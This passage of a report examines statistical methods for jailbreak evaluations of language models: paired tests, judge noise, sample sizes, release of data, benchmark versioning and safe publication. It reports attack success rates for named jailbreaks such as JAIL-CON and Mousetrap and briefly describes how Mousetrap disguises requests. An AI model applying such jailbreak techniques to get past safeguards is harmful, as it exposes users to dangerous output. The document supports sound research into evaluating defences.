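A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9 or more about 0.3% of the time. With few changed labels, an exact calculation is safer. If a coin were tossed 25 times, the results would split 20 to 5 or more unevenly about 0.4% of the time. The judges therefore almost certainly differ in how readily they report success.

Miller's formula for paired differences gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points for the size of the fall. Treating the two rates as unrelated would give a wider interval, about 1 to 29 points. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the outcome for each request.

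The same calculation gives a less certain answer for the new model. Suppose its 5-point improvement comes from 13 requests where the attack went from succeeding to failing and 8 where it went from failing to succeeding. Flipping a fair coin 21 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in attack success rate runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4, so the new model could be considerably more robust or slightly less robust.

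The developer would need about 660 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point fall, according to Miller's sample-size formula. Kaplan's test used 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate from 87.1% to 78.6%, but the test was too small to show whether that 8.5-point fall was real.

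*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an analysis of variance that extends the paired comparison to more than two setups. With only two, the analysis gives the same result as Miller's paired test.

### Repeating responses and complete runs

Part of the error comes from which requests are in the test, and part from the randomness of the model's answers. Sampling more answers to each request reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further answers would help little, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

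Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove randomness, because this can shift the average score or make results vary more between questions. The exception is when the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature.

Repeated responses within one run don't replace repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues count their experiment with 100 responses per request as a single run, because they carried out the whole procedure only once. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, about 14 of 100 requests had a different outcome when the same attack ran again. In the invented example, 21 requests had a different outcome with the new model, so running the attack again might account for many of those changes.

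Kaplan measured this kind of noise by sampling each of 40 model setups twice and comparing the results, which should differ only by chance. On the questions about resources and power, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly indicated a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance predicts. Noise from the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in Kaplan's comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge would.

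The judge accounts for about 15 points of the 25-point fall in the example, and this part is well established. The template and the model account for about 5 points each, but both figures are uncertain. The results don't establish that the new model is more robust.

### What does a paper need to release?

Other researchers can repeat this diagnosis only if they have enough of the original data. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments on Generation Exploitation because the saved data were not detailed enough to reanalyse. The following list draws mainly on the minimum record that Nguyen and colleagues propose:

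| What to release | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The text of each request, with an identifier and the selection rule | Comparing the same requests in pairs |
| Model and tokenizer versions, precision, chat template, system prompt, decoding settings and software versions | Re-running the baseline and changing one component at a time |
| Attack code, settings, random seeds, number of searches and stopping rule | Repeating complete runs |
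| Every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries | Rescoring, and recalculating the ASR for smaller budgets |
| The judge's version, instructions, raw scores and threshold, and which responses it read | Applying the old judge to new responses |
| The outcome for each request in each complete run, with and without the attack | Paired tests and estimates of variation between runs |
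| Human labels, with the instructions and sampling method | Estimating the judge's errors for each system |

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to meet this standard. They did not repeat their complete experiment or document every attempt at each request, so nobody can apply a paired test to their results.

Beyer and colleagues focus more on test design. They want larger datasets, several judges, and comparisons of attacks at either equal budgets or equal success rates. They also want every defence paper to report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Their advice would reduce noise in future studies, while the record Nguyen and colleagues propose would help researchers explain a discrepancy after it appears.

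The shared testing software in *Jailbreak Foundry* automates some of this work. It keeps the requests and judge the same, and saves the configuration, cost and a record for each request. This is more reliable than expecting every research team to remember a checklist. But if the shared judge is biased against one model, every test will repeat the bias, so researchers still need human labels.

The recommendations also conflict on randomness. Fang et al. use fixed seeds or deterministic settings where they can, which makes results easier to reproduce. Beyer et al. and Nguyen et al. want tests to sample responses as real products do. A researcher can follow both recommendations by using a deterministic run to check the software and sampled runs to estimate the ASR.

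Many researchers still write their own software. According to Beyer and colleagues, these researchers find shared frameworks inflexible, unreliable and too complicated, and universities give little credit for maintaining them.

### Fixed or updated benchmarks?

A benchmark with fixed requests, attacks and judging rules lets researchers compare models released years apart. Beyer and colleagues point to research on image classifiers, where shared datasets and public leaderboards made results more reliable. Researchers in that field also set precise limits on the attacker, such as allowing each pixel's value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Language-model researchers have no agreed equivalent, so a fixed jailbreak benchmark involves more arbitrary choices.

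A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. When Fang and colleagues re-ran TAP and AIM against older GPT models, each attack succeeded on more than 85% of requests, but neither succeeded on any request against GPT-5.1 in the standardised test. A benchmark with only these two attacks would have made GPT-5.1 look completely resistant to jailbreaks, although one version of JAIL-CON succeeded on 94% of the same requests. GPT-OSS-120B had an average ASR of 9% across 30 attacks, but Mousetrap, which has the model reconstruct a disguised request in steps, had an ASR of 82% against it.

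Adding new attacks solves this problem but makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Suppose an old model scores 30% on version 1 of a benchmark, where lower is better, and 45% on version 2, which has stronger attacks. A new model that scores 35% on version 2 is 10 points better than the old one on the same test, but it would seem less robust if its score were compared with the old model's 30% on version 1.

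Benchmark maintainers can keep a fixed core of attacks for comparisons over time, add new attacks in numbered versions, and run several older models on each new version. If the judge is a hosted model, it also needs numbered versions, and several older models need to be rescored with each new one. Fang and colleagues list numbered releases, with tests that preserve historical comparisons, as future work.

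### What does the diagnosis cost?

Rescoring takes less compute than running an attack. A crossed design with two templates and two models needs four complete runs. With GCG's default settings and 100 requests, that would take about 102 million forward passes, or about 307 million if each run were done three times. Researchers can save compute by rescoring first and running the full design only if the remaining difference is large enough to matter.

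Beyer and colleagues also present the case against demanding so much. They defend small tests and point out that image generation improved rapidly even though its standard measures disagreed with human perception. This is a good argument for tolerating noisy results in early research. It is less persuasive when a company must decide whether a defence is ready to release, because a wrong decision could expose users before later research corrects it.

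### Publishing without spreading harm

The most useful record for rescoring is also the most dangerous to publish, because it may contain working attack prompts and harmful instructions. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their software makes known attacks easier to run, which could help criminals as well as researchers. Nguyen and colleagues printed their 50 test requests but no usable harmful responses. They recommend that researchers keep the information needed for an audit, handle sensitive outputs appropriately, and protect annotators from unnecessary exposure to harmful text.

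Researchers could publish the settings, the judge's scores and the outcome for each request, and share the full prompts and responses only with vetted researchers. Anyone could then calculate confidence intervals and run McNemar's test, but only the vetted researchers could rescore the responses or check the human labels. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the restricted files would let them confirm that the files hadn't changed since the original study.
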